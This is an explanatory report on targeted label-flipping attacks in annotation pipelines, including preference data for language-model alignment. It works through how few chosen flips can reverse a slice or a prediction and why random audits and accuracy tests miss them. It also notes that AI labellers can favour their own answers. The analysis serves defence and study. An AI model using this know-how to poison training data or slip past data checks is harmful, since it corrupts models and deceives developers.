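# Targeted label-flipping attacks on annotation pipelines, and how they differ from broad data poisoning

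## What is an annotation pipeline, and who can change a label in it?

In a targeted label-flipping attack, the attacker replaces a small number of correct labels in a machine-learning model's training data with wrong ones, leaving the labelled items unchanged. The aim is to make the model go wrong on chosen inputs, or in one chosen respect, and behave normally otherwise. For example, an attacked spam filter might let through messages from a single sender, and an attacked chatbot might favour one company's product whenever a customer asks for advice.

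The technique is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change what a model does. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first poisoning attacks targeted a method for recognising computer worms in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Some poisoning is broad and lowers a model's performance across most inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on labels alone from attacks on inputs alone and attacks on both, which include adding fabricated items (data injection). Someone who can only flip labels is limited to the items already in the dataset, but needs no more access than an ordinary annotator has. For models trained on human preferences, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack "arguably the most realistic scenario".

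In this report, an annotator is a person or AI system that attaches a label to a training item. The annotation pipeline is everything between choosing the items and handing finished labels to the training program.

### A class label: spam or not spam

Suppose an email provider wants to train a spam filter. It selects a sample of messages, and its software assigns each one to one or more annotators, who read it and click "spam" or "not spam". If several annotators label the same message, the software merges their answers, most simply by majority vote. A supervisor then re-reads some of the work to check its quality, and the provider may also have mixed in gold questions, which are items whose correct label it already knows. The label then goes into a database, in the same row as the message, and stays there until the training program reads it.

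The filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. A simple one turns each message into a list of numbers (which words it contains, who sent it), multiplies each number by a weight, and converts the total into a probability of spam. Training compares that probability with the label and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the formula for the adjustment in this type of model. Up to a constant, each message contributes (p − t) × x, where p is the model's current probability of spam, t is 1 if the label is "spam" and 0 if not, and x is the message's list of numbers.

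Under this formula, if the model already gives a spam message a 0.9 probability of being spam, the correct label contributes −0.1 × x, which moves the weights slightly in the right direction. The flipped label contributes +0.9 × x, which is nine times as large and moves them in the wrong direction. Because the error is multiplied by x, the flip changes the weights for features this message contains, so it most affects how the filter treats similar messages.

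### A preference label: answer A or answer B

Many tasks, such as writing a short story, have no single correct answer, but most readers can say which of two stories they prefer. A preference label records this kind of judgement about two answers from a language model. Developers use these labels to turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for doing this.

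*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline run at the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers selected prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied the annotators. Three to five annotators independently scored each pair of answers from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no zero, and each wrote a sentence or two justifying the score. An annotator could also declare both answers invalid.

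The team then merged the scores by averaging the three that agreed most and rounding the result. It discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Scores of −2, −2, −1 and 3 would become −2, because the rule drops the 3 and the other three average −1.67. A single "invalid" verdict removed the pair, so one annotator could delete a pair but not flip its label. For the earlier dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024), the contractor also put every annotation through at least two human reviews and removed the work of annotators it considered untrusted.

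In RLHF the stored labels first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and A has a 73% chance of winning; with equal scores, the chance is 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In this example, a label of "A" widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had assigned to B winning, while a flipped label narrows it in proportion to 0.73. As with the spam filter, a wrong label has the largest effect where the model had assigned a fairly high probability to the right answer.

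The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. A flipped label therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, by changing the reward model, which scores many answers that no annotator read.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It computes the score from the language model itself, as r(A) = τ × log(π(A) / π₀(A)), where π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability the starting model gave it, and τ is a constant that sets how far the model may drift. With this score in the Bradley–Terry formula, training on each preference label directly raises the language model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Kusaka and colleagues note that the two methods share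 the same optimal model in theory, so a corrupted set of labels pushes both towards the same model.

### Where developers get their labels

Leading developers draw on hired people, their own users and other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers hired through data platforms who do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex (subject to users' settings), data that vendors and experienced professionals created, and synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google on a similar mixture for Gemini 3 Pro, and Mistral on its use of users' inputs to its products and the outputs they receive.

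Human annotation is a large business. Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and it pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the people who do the work. Those figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. Some of this money buys written answers, scoring guides and tests rather than labels in the narrow sense.

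It is harder to establish how much of the labelling AI now does. The practice is not new. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a training phase in which an AI system, following written principles, picked the more harmless of the model's answers, with no human data on harmlessness. The company's *Claude's new constitution* adds that Claude ranks possible responses for use in training its successors. But neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's account of its training data and crowd workers gives the share of labels made by AI, and no leading developer appears to publish one. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review of the training-data summaries that EU law requires, criticises unclear language, including on synthetic data. The makers of major models also virtually stopped reporting human annotators' backgrounds and training after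 2022, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an open project's pipeline that mixes human and AI labels. The human labels form a "gold" set. For each new pair, the software retrieves similar pairs from that set and shows them, with their labels, to several language models. The models' merged verdict goes into a "silver" set. A flipped gold label could therefore train the reward model wrongly on one pair and also serve as a bad example each time the AI labellers judge a similar pair.

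### Who can change a label

People and systems handle a label at several points between its assignment and its use in training, and their positions differ considerably. The table shows the typical case, but contracts and software vary.

| Who | What they can see | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| A hired annotator | The guidelines and the items in their own queue | Their own labels on those items |
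| A colluding group | All the items its members receive, and which ones they share | Its members' labels, and the merged label wherever they outvote the rest |
| An insider at a labelling company | Individual answers, annotators' records, merging rules, often the gold questions | Labels, assignments, guidelines, and who stays on the project |
| Someone with access to the labelling tool or database | Stored records, sometimes the whole dataset | Any label the account can write to, even after the checks |
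| An end user whose votes the developer reuses | Their own conversations | Their votes on the answers they received |
| An AI labeller | The items and instructions in its prompt | Every label the pipeline takes from it |

Hired annotators see the least of the pipeline. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators saw a query and two anonymous reports side by side, and had to choose one. Many annotators do not know whose model they are training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a Mercor worker, under the pseudonym Katya, whose managers spoke only of "the client". Her work then went to reviewers. One annotator can also contribute a tiny share of the labels. The NVIDIA dataset had over 6,400 annotators for about 40,000 pairs, or roughly 20 to 30 judgements each, though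 this average doesn't show how many the busiest annotators made.

An insider can shift labels without editing them. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's clustered around the middle of the scale. They suspected that Scale AI had trained its annotators, openly or not, to judge more strongly. Easier prompts in Translated's share may also explain the difference. Still, if training can shift thousands of labels by accident, a manager could use it to shift them deliberately.

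Write access to the database is more dangerous for a different reason. It lets someone change labels after voting and review, so nobody will catch the change unless they compare the stored labels with the originals. An outsider can get the same access by breaking in; 茄子 mentions a supply-chain attack on Mercor in March 2026, after which Meta suspended its work with the company.

An AI labeller can skew labels even when nobody intends harm. Some earlier preference datasets used GPT-4 in place of people, and GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. An attacker who controls the labeller or its instructions could add their own preference to everything it labels.

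### Mistakes, carelessness and attacks

Most wrong labels have no attacker behind them. Some are honest errors, and on preference tasks it may be unclear whether there was an error at all. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on just under 80% of 300 sampled items. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each answer and found that their spread varied substantially between answers. The NVIDIA dataset reports much closer agreement, which it attributes partly to filtering out the outliers first.

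Careless work is different, because the annotator could have got the item right. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gave people tables of emissions data in which an AI system had already filled in labels, and asked them to correct its mistakes. Participants with a more positive view of AI corrected fewer of them.

A deliberate flip produces the same database entry as an honest mistake or a careless one. The pattern over many items may reveal the attack, because honest mistakes tend to cluster on hard items and careless ones tend to appear throughout a person's work, while an attacker flips labels where it helps the attack.

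To assess how dangerous deliberate label flips are, researchers first define a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST distinguishes an availability breakdown, which makes a system unusable for others, from an integrity violation, which makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants. Broad poisoning is an availability attack, and targeted flipping is an integrity attack. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning full knowledge of the training data and the model, to "black-box", meaning almost nothing beyond what any user could find out.

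A label-flipping attacker is limited by a budget of flips. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split this budget into k, the fraction of the data whose labels the attacker could change, and b, the fraction of those labels the attacker does change. The corrupted share of the data is k × b. An attacker who handles 10% of the items and flips half of them corrupts 5% of the data, as does one who handles half the items and flips a tenth of them. In their experiments, which aimed at broad damage, wider access with a smaller fraction flipped could do more harm than narrow access with a larger fraction flipped, presumably because the attacker has more items to choose from.

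In both label-flipping papers, the attacker knows a lot. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker reads the model's parameters at every round of training and uses them to choose new flips, and Kusaka and colleagues' attacker has the entire labelled dataset. A database intruder might know almost as much. Katya, who did not know whose model she was working on, would probably need many more flips to get the same result.

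## How does targeted label flipping differ from broad data poisoning?

A poisoning attack has a method, which is what the attacker alters, and a goal, which is either general damage or one chosen change. Writers often confuse the two. Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by method and, separately, by goal. They treat backdoors, in which the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger, as a goal of their own. The table below puts backdoors under "a chosen change" because a backdoored model misbehaves only where the attacker intends.

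| What the attacker alters | Goal: general damage | Goal: a chosen change |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Random flips; flips optimised to maximise overall error | Targeted flips; label-only backdoors |
| Items only (clean-label poisoning) | Small changes to every image, so that models trained on the set perform badly | Small changes to a few images, so that the model misreads one chosen picture; clean-label backdoors |
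| Whole new examples (data injection), or items and labels together | Injected spam full of everyday words | Fake ratings that promote one product; most backdoors |

Label flipping and broad poisoning therefore overlap. Flipping labels at random across a dataset is a form of broad poisoning, and an attack can be targeted without flipping any labels, as when an attacker creates fake users to push one product up a shop's recommendations.

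### NIST's definitions

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy (numbered AI 100-2), define the main terms roughly as follows:

- Label flipping: data poisoning by an adversary who "is restricted to changing the training labels".
- Availability poisoning: poisoning that degrades the model indiscriminately, on all samples.
- Targeted poisoning: poisoning that changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples.
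- Backdoor poisoning: poisoning that makes the model behave as the adversary chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern.
- Clean-label poisoning: poisoning by an adversary who controls training examples but not their labels.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, focused on attacks on AI agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

The 2025 glossary defines label flipping narrowly, but the body of the same document uses the term for generating training examples with wrong or altered labels, which would include injecting new examples. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) uses it more loosely still, for an early attack on the spam filter SpamBayes that flipped no labels. The adversary wrote spam emails padded with harmless words and let them enter the training set, correctly marked as spam. The difference matters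 when judging annotation pipelines, because an attacker who can write new examples has options that an annotator lacks, so the glossary's narrow definition is the one that fits an annotator.

The meaning of "targeted" is also unsettled. Qiu calls an attack targeted if the attacker picks which wrong class the model should give, and indiscriminate if any wrong class will do. With two classes, each input has only one wrong class, and Qiu accepts that this distinction then more or less disappears. Attacks on chosen inputs still differ from attacks on all inputs, since someone attacking a spam filter can decide whose spam gets through.

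NIST's wording fits classifiers better than chatbots. A chatbot that favours one company's product may do so in thousands of conversations, so a narrow change can affect more than a small number of samples. In their chapter on generative models, Vassilev and colleagues extend the term to bad answers on any query that contains a particular trigger word, which is very close to a backdoor. A scale seems more useful, running from a single input, through a slice (a subset of items that share a feature, such as a topic or a customer group), to a whole class, and then to all inputs.

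### Broad flips came first

Early research on label flipping looked at attacks meant to damage a classifier's performance in general, not on a particular input. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) both attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on each side. Biggio's team compared random flips with flips chosen to do more harm, and looked for a way to make the classifier tolerate them. Xiao's team limited the number of labels the attacker could flip and searched for the set of flips that would make the retrained classifier err most often.

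The standard penalty in a support vector machine shows why chosen flips hurt it more than random ones. For an item with label y (+1 or −1) and score f(x), the penalty is

max(0, 1 − y × f(x)).

An item with label +1 and a score of 3 lies well inside its own class and has a loss of 0. If someone flips its label to −1, the loss rises to 4, and training will move the boundary to reduce it. Flipping the label of an item with a score of 0.2 raises its loss only from 0.8 to 1.2. An attacker who knows the scores can choose the flips that move the boundary most, although finding the best combination is a difficult search problem.

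Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also damaged support vector machines in 2012 by inserting crafted training points, so there were already two methods for the same broad goal. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, credit a 2017 paper by Burkard and Lagesse as the first to study targeted poisoning rather than general degradation. That can be true only of attacks of this mathematical type, because the SpamBayes attack is older and Qiu lists it as usable for either goal.

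Most later work on targeted poisoning assumes an attacker who cannot change the labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is because label flipping is so effective for targeted attacks that little is left to solve when the attacker controls the labels. They give malware detection as a realistic example of the harder case, without label control, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software decides its label.

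One clean-label method, the feature collision attack, shows how much extra work the attacker then has. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photo of a fish a dog. They take an ordinary dog picture, x_b, and look for an altered version, x, that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β × ‖x − x_b‖²,

where x_t is the fish photo and f turns a picture into the list of numbers the classifier works with. The first term moves the altered picture towards the fish in the classifier's terms. The second keeps it looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two. An honest annotator will label the result "dog", correctly, and training on enough such pictures teaches the model that things resembling the fish photo are dogs. Goldblum and colleagues report that these attacks are brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's model and training settings. An annotator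 with the right items in their queue could skip all of this and simply relabel them.

Changing items without changing their labels can also cause general damage, and the person doing it is not always an intruder. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method that alters every image in a dataset so that models trained on it cannot reach high accuracy. A social media company could use it to stop competitors from training on its users' pictures.

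Backdoor attacks usually change both items and labels. In the first such attack on image classifiers, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The model learned to give that class whenever the patch appeared. FLIP, which Zhao and colleagues cite, plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. With either kind of backdoor, someone must later put the trigger into an input, but a targeted flip works without one. Once the model has learned to favour a product, customers set off the behaviour by asking ordinary questions.

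### A worked example

Suppose an email provider has a training set of 10,000 messages, including a slice of 120 spam messages from one bulk sender. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the filter sorts messages into groups of similar ones and gives each new message the most common label in its group. The sender's messages make up one group, and the other 9,880 fall into groups of about the same size. All messages in a group have the same correct label, so the filter makes no mistakes before any attack.

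| | 100 random flips | 70 flips inside the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels changed | 1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong labels in the slice | About 1 of 120 | 70 of 120 (58%) |
| Commonest label in the slice | Spam | Not spam |
| Accuracy on the slice | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy overall | 100% | 98.8% |

The slice holds 1.2% of the messages, so 100 random flips put an average of 1.2 wrong labels in it. About three times in ten, they put none there. Correct labels still far outnumber wrong ones in every group, so the filter works as before.

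The targeted attacker flips 70 labels, fewer than the random flipper, and leaves only 50 correct labels in the slice. As a result, the filter lets through everything the sender writes. If new mail arrives in the same proportions as the training set, overall accuracy drops by 1.2 points.

The targeted attack also has to flip more than half of the slice's labels to work. With 59 flips, the correct labels still outnumber the flipped ones 61 to 59, so the result doesn't change, but 61 flips reverse it. Random flips would need to reach about half of all labels, some 5,000, before the slice was evenly split between correct and incorrect labels, and by then the whole dataset would be useless.

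In this simple model, the best way to cause broad damage by flipping labels is to repeat the targeted attack in many groups. Taking over ten groups of 120 labels each takes 610 flips and lowers overall accuracy to 88%. The same 610 flips scattered at random would put about seven wrong labels in each group and change no answers.

Real models follow the local majority less closely. The linear spam filter described earlier uses the same weights for every message, so flipping labels in one slice can also affect messages from other senders who use similar words, and overall accuracy may fall by more than 1.2 points. Deep neural networks, by contrast, have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse on clean ones, as Zhao and colleagues point out. An attacker may therefore not need a local majority of flipped labels for some inputs.

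### Access, effort and repair

An attacker who wants broad damage can flip any labels they are assigned, but a targeted attacker needs to reach the slice, which is hard when work is assigned at random. In the example, an annotator who labels 100 randomly assigned messages will see one or two from the sender. To receive 61 of the 120, they would have to label about half the dataset, over 5,000 messages, and label nearly all of them honestly. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's terms, k would be about 51% and b about 1.2%. But many pipelines don't assign work at random. If the provider sends everything on one subject to the same few specialists, those specialists may label the whole slice. An insider who controls assignments, or an intruder in the database, can also reach the slice without relying on chance.

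Targeted flipping requires few label changes once an attacker has access. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues warn that an availability attack by label flipping may need a large percentage of the training data. They also report that subpopulation attacks, which target a whole slice of the data, need more poisoned samples as the slice grows. The local-majority filter follows the same pattern, since 31 flips would be enough to defeat it on a slice of 60 messages. Rare topics and small customer groups are therefore the easiest targets, at least when the attacker can find enough of their items.

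Whether a more precise attack takes more expertise depends on which attacks are compared. Random flips require no knowledge, while flips optimised to increase overall error may require full access to the model and its training data. A slice attack falls between them. The attacker must recognise which items belong to the slice, often just by reading them, but, according to Vassilev and colleagues, needs to know very little about the model. Targeting one specific input is harder because the attacker must also work out which training items influence the model's answer to it.

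The two attacks differ more clearly in their visible effects. Vassilev and colleagues consider availability attacks usually detectable from standard measures such as accuracy, because they cause a large drop. The 70 flips in the example would add about 12 errors to a test on 1,000 messages. If the filter normally made 50 errors in such a test, chance alone would typically move that figure up or down by about seven, so 12 more would be weak evidence that anything had changed. Accuracy on that one sender's messages would be zero, but the provider would have to think of measuring it.

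The damage is easier to repair when the developer knows where to look. After a broad attack, the developer knows that something is wrong, but the bad labels may be anywhere, so the practical remedy may be to relabel in bulk or go back to an older copy of the data. After a targeted attack, a single complaint about the sender could be enough to show the developer which labels to check. Someone then re-reads 120 messages, corrects the labels and retrains the filter.

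Without that complaint, routine checks would do little. If staff re-read 1,000 messages at random, they would find about seven of the 70 flips, mixed in with honest mistakes. Correcting those seven would leave 63 wrong labels and 57 right ones, and the sender's spam would still get through.

Retraining a large language model also takes much more work than retraining a spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues define machine unlearning as selectively removing the influence of particular training points from a model. Approximate versions may avoid retraining from scratch, but the developer still has to know which points to remove.

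### "Label flipping" in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals or phones, train one shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. In this field, "label-flipping attack" usually has the narrower meaning of an attack in which dishonest participants relabel every item of one chosen class in their own data as another chosen class. With handwritten digits, they might label all their sevens as ones and then train as normal.

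Suppose 10 of 100 participants do this, and every participant holds the same number of each digit. Then 10% of the sevens are mislabeled, or 1% of all labels. A learner that followed the local majority would not be affected by these wrong labels, but in practice the effect depends on how the server combines the participants' changes. If the attack succeeded completely, the model would classify every seven as a one, and overall accuracy would fall by ten points. This is a targeted attack in Qiu's sense, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give, but its effect is much easier to notice than the loss of a 120-item slice.

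A federated attacker's position also differs from an annotator's. According to Goldblum and colleagues, federated attackers control their own items, their labels and the changes they send to the server, but they hold only a small part of the training data and don't know what the rest looks like. Unlike an annotator, a participant who can send the server any changes they like has more direct ways to corrupt the model than flipping labels.

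Checking labels is also harder for a federated server than for the email provider, which can re-read a message later or ask a second person to label it. The server never receives the items or their labels. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides each participant's changes and reveals only the combined result, so the server cannot screen individual contributions for corruption.

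## How can a few flipped labels change a classifier's answer on chosen inputs?

Most classifiers weigh their training items unequally, unlike a spam filter that follows the local majority and gives every message in a group equal weight. For any one input, some items have a large effect on the answer and many have almost none, so an attacker who can identify the influential items may need to flip only a few labels.

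### Predictions as weighted sums

In the simplest case, a model's score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels:

score = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

Each label y is +1 (spam) or −1 (not spam), and the model classifies a new message as spam if its score is positive. The weights a depend on the items, for example on how closely each one resembles the new message, but not on the labels. Least-squares regression and methods that average the labels of nearby items both work this way.

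Suppose seven training items contribute to the score of one message as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| After flipping A | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| After flipping A and B | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

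A flip lowers the score by twice the item's contribution, because it takes away the item's support and puts the same amount on the other side. The flips don't interfere with one another, so any set of flips lowers the score by twice the sum of its contributions. No two items can add up to more than the two largest, and the same holds for any other number, so taking the largest first is always optimal here. It also shows that one flip can't be enough: the best one lowers the score by 0.60, and the attacker needs more than 0.65. (That is a small certificate, a proof that the answer survives one flip.)

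Random flips are much less effective. Only six of the 21 possible pairs reverse the answer. The average contribution is about 0.09, so a random flip lowers the score by about 0.19 on average, and the expected score becomes negative only after four of the seven labels are flipped.

The attack needs only a few flips because a few items contribute most of the score. If 1,000 items contributed 0.00065 each, the score would still be 0.65, but the attacker would have to flip 501 of them and could do no better than picking them at random.

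### Logistic regression and influence functions

The linear spam filter is a logistic regression, and its labels affect the answer only through training. An attacker can use influence functions to estimate how flipping labels would change the answer without retraining the filter. Testing every possible pair of flips by retraining would take about 50 million runs for 10,000 messages.

How far a changed label moves a model's parameters depends on two quantities, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, which is how fast the error rises as that parameter increases. Training ends where the gradient of the total error is zero. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each of those numbers changes as each parameter moves, so it measures how sharply the error curves around the trained model. The more gently the error curves in a given direction, the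 further a changed label can move the parameters that way.

For each item i, let gᵢ be the gradient of its error under the wrong label minus the gradient under the right one. Once the attacker has flipped a set of labels, the total gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero, and training moves the parameters until it is. With N training items, the move is approximately

Δw = −(1/N) × H⁻¹ × (sum of gᵢ over the flipped items).

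*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) prints this formula with a plus sign, both in the text and in the algorithm. The sign should be a minus, as the spam filter shows. Each message contributes (p − t) × x to the gradient, so changing a label from "spam" to "not spam" changes the contribution from (p − 1) × x to p × x, an increase of x. With the minus sign, the formula correctly gives an identical message a lower spam score after the flip, whereas the plus sign would give it a higher one.

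The plus sign is correct for removing items instead of relabelling them, so it may have come from a companion paper on removal, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. It is probably only a misprint, because flips chosen with the wrong sign would have strengthened the predictions that the experiments set out to reverse, and many of those predictions did reverse.

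The algorithm uses the weighted sum to estimate how much each possible flip would change the predicted probability for the chosen input. It then selects flips, starting with the largest estimated change, until their combined effect is estimated to move the probability across the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues did this in less than a third of a second per prediction on an ordinary laptop chip.

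A filter with a single weight provides a simple check on the influence estimate. Suppose the weight applies when a message contains the word "refund", and 80 training messages contain it, 48 of them labeled "spam". Without any penalty on large weights, the trained filter gives messages with the word a spam probability of 48/80, or 60%. The attacker needs nine flips to push that below half, since eight only produce a tie. The influence estimate of eight flips is therefore close to the actual number.

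Now suppose 76 of the 80 have the label "spam". The attacker needs 37 flips, but the formula gives an estimate of 12 because it uses the curvature at the starting point for every flip. When a model is very confident, the curve is almost flat at first, so the first flips move the weight a long way and later ones move it less and less.

### Relabelling to reverse one prediction

Yang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using logistic regression. They represented text either as word counts or as features from BERT, an older language model. The loan data are a table of applicants' details, so they have only one representation. For each test item, the algorithm looked for a set of training labels to flip, and the researchers then flipped those labels and retrained the model.

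| Dataset | Training items | Algorithm found a set | Prediction reversed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 61% | 49% |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 100% | 72–73% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 76–77% | 39–40% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 99% | 86–87% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 100% | 68–75% |

The abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training items "can always flip a prediction" is too strong. Retraining reversed the predictions for between 39% and 87% of all test items, and the body of the paper uses the more cautious "usually" and "many test points". The 2% limit doesn't always hold either. The relabelled sets averaged 67 items for loans (0.3% of the data) and 49 for hate speech (0.5%), but about 139 for movie reviews, which is already 2%.

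A prediction may still be vulnerable when one set fails to change it, because a different set might have worked. The sets may also be larger than necessary. Yang, Jain and Wallace found that, when items were removed rather than relabeled, repeating the search inside the first set with updated estimates cut the set's average size from 808 items to 415 on the hate-speech data with word counts.

Relabelling took far fewer items than removal. The improved removal method needed an average of 440 items for loans, 637 for movie reviews and 412 for hate speech. The gradient formula may explain the gap. If the model gives a spam message a 0.9 probability of being spam, deleting the message removes a contribution of only 0.1 × x to the gradient, while flipping its label changes the contribution by x, ten times as much.

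Two other findings would help an attacker. Some high-confidence predictions still depended on a handful of labels, so confidence is a poor guide to how easily a prediction can be changed. And when the researchers added random errors to the training labels, the number of flips needed fell clearly as the error rate rose to 30%, while accuracy barely changed. Accidental labeling errors may therefore make a classifier easier to attack without noticeably lowering its score on a standard test.

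In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the hate-speech items. The model then classed a harmless sentence about the people who "pay their wages" as hate speech. Correcting the label on a single training item, the one-word text "Worker.", fixed the error. They built the method for people who want to contest an automated decision by finding the bad labels behind it, but they acknowledge that someone could run it in reverse.

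Influence functions are dependable only for models like logistic regression, whose error has a single lowest point. Deep networks lack this property, so the evidence on them comes from training them on altered labels and measuring the result.

### Attacks on a whole slice

To reverse one prediction, an attacker must know the exact input in advance. But an attacker who wants a filter to pass everything from one sender has to affect messages that nobody has written yet.

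In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) study this problem and measure two outcomes on fresh test data. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the slice, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. The attacker wants high target damage and close to zero collateral damage.

The attacker first chooses a slice of the data. They can define it by known features, such as a combination of education level, race and gender in census records. Or they can train their own model on similar data, group the items that this model treats as alike, and pick a group. The slice has to be distinct from the rest of the data, or the attack will also affect other inputs. The attacker then takes items from the slice, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set.

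The method therefore injects data without relabelling any, although its inventors call this step label flipping. Under the local-majority rule, changing the majority in a slice of 120 correctly labelled messages takes 121 added messages with wrong labels but only 61 flips, because each flip also removes a correct label. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a label-flipping attack on a slice as a transformation of the training set, which is closer to what an annotator can do.

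On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, adding 126 images (around 0.5% of the training set) produced a 74% error rate on one slice and left accuracy elsewhere about the same. On a face dataset, adding 29 images raised the error rate on one slice by 50%.

The damage was much smaller in other slices. On the census records, Jagielski and colleagues added as many wrong items as the slice had real ones. The error rate rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit slice but by only 15 on average across the ten worst. For the face data, the figures were 40 and 9 points in a version that retrained only the model's last layer. An attacker who will settle for any vulnerable slice can choose one of the worst-hit, but one who wants a particular customer group cannot choose how vulnerable it is. The results for single slices are noisy. Doubling the number of wrong items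 in the census data reduced the damage in the worst-hit slice from 47 points to 25, and those slices had no more than 100 items each.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tests true relabelling on a classifier that tells trucks from cars and other classes. It reports that changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Doubling or quadrupling the number of flips made no real difference, so fewer than 48 may be enough. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, or fewer than 300 examples, so the attack changed about one truck label in six, whereas fooling a local-majority filter would have required changing more than half.

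Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack. Misclassifying nearly all of a class that makes up 3% of the items should lower accuracy by up to 2.9 points, but according to the paper, a change of that size is within the normal variation between training runs.

### Choosing new flips in every round of training

In a gradient attack, a dishonest participant in shared training sends harmful updates directly to the server. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested how much of that damage an attacker can do with label flips alone.

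In every round, their attacker goes through the items under their control and calculates how much a wrong label on each would turn the combined update away from its honest direction:

gain = (Δ_c − Δ_y) · x

Here Δ is the honest gradient (with one row per class), y is the item's true class, c is the best alternative, and x is the item's list of features. The server averages all contributions, so the gains add up. The attacker flips the labels with the largest gains, and the paper proves that this is the best choice for that round. The proof doesn't cover training as a whole, since the best flips in one round may lead to a model that is harder to damage later.

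On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, including in a small neural network that the proof does not cover. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tried servers that replace the average with a median or discard extreme values. Even then, the chosen flips did nearly as much damage as "Little is Enough", an established gradient attack.

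This supports the general point that a knowledgeable attacker gets much more out of each flip, but it is less relevant to annotation, because an annotator usually labels an item once, before training starts, and can't revise the label every time the model changes. The same equations would let an attacker steer the model towards chosen parameters, but the paper's experiments cover only the broad attack.

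### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

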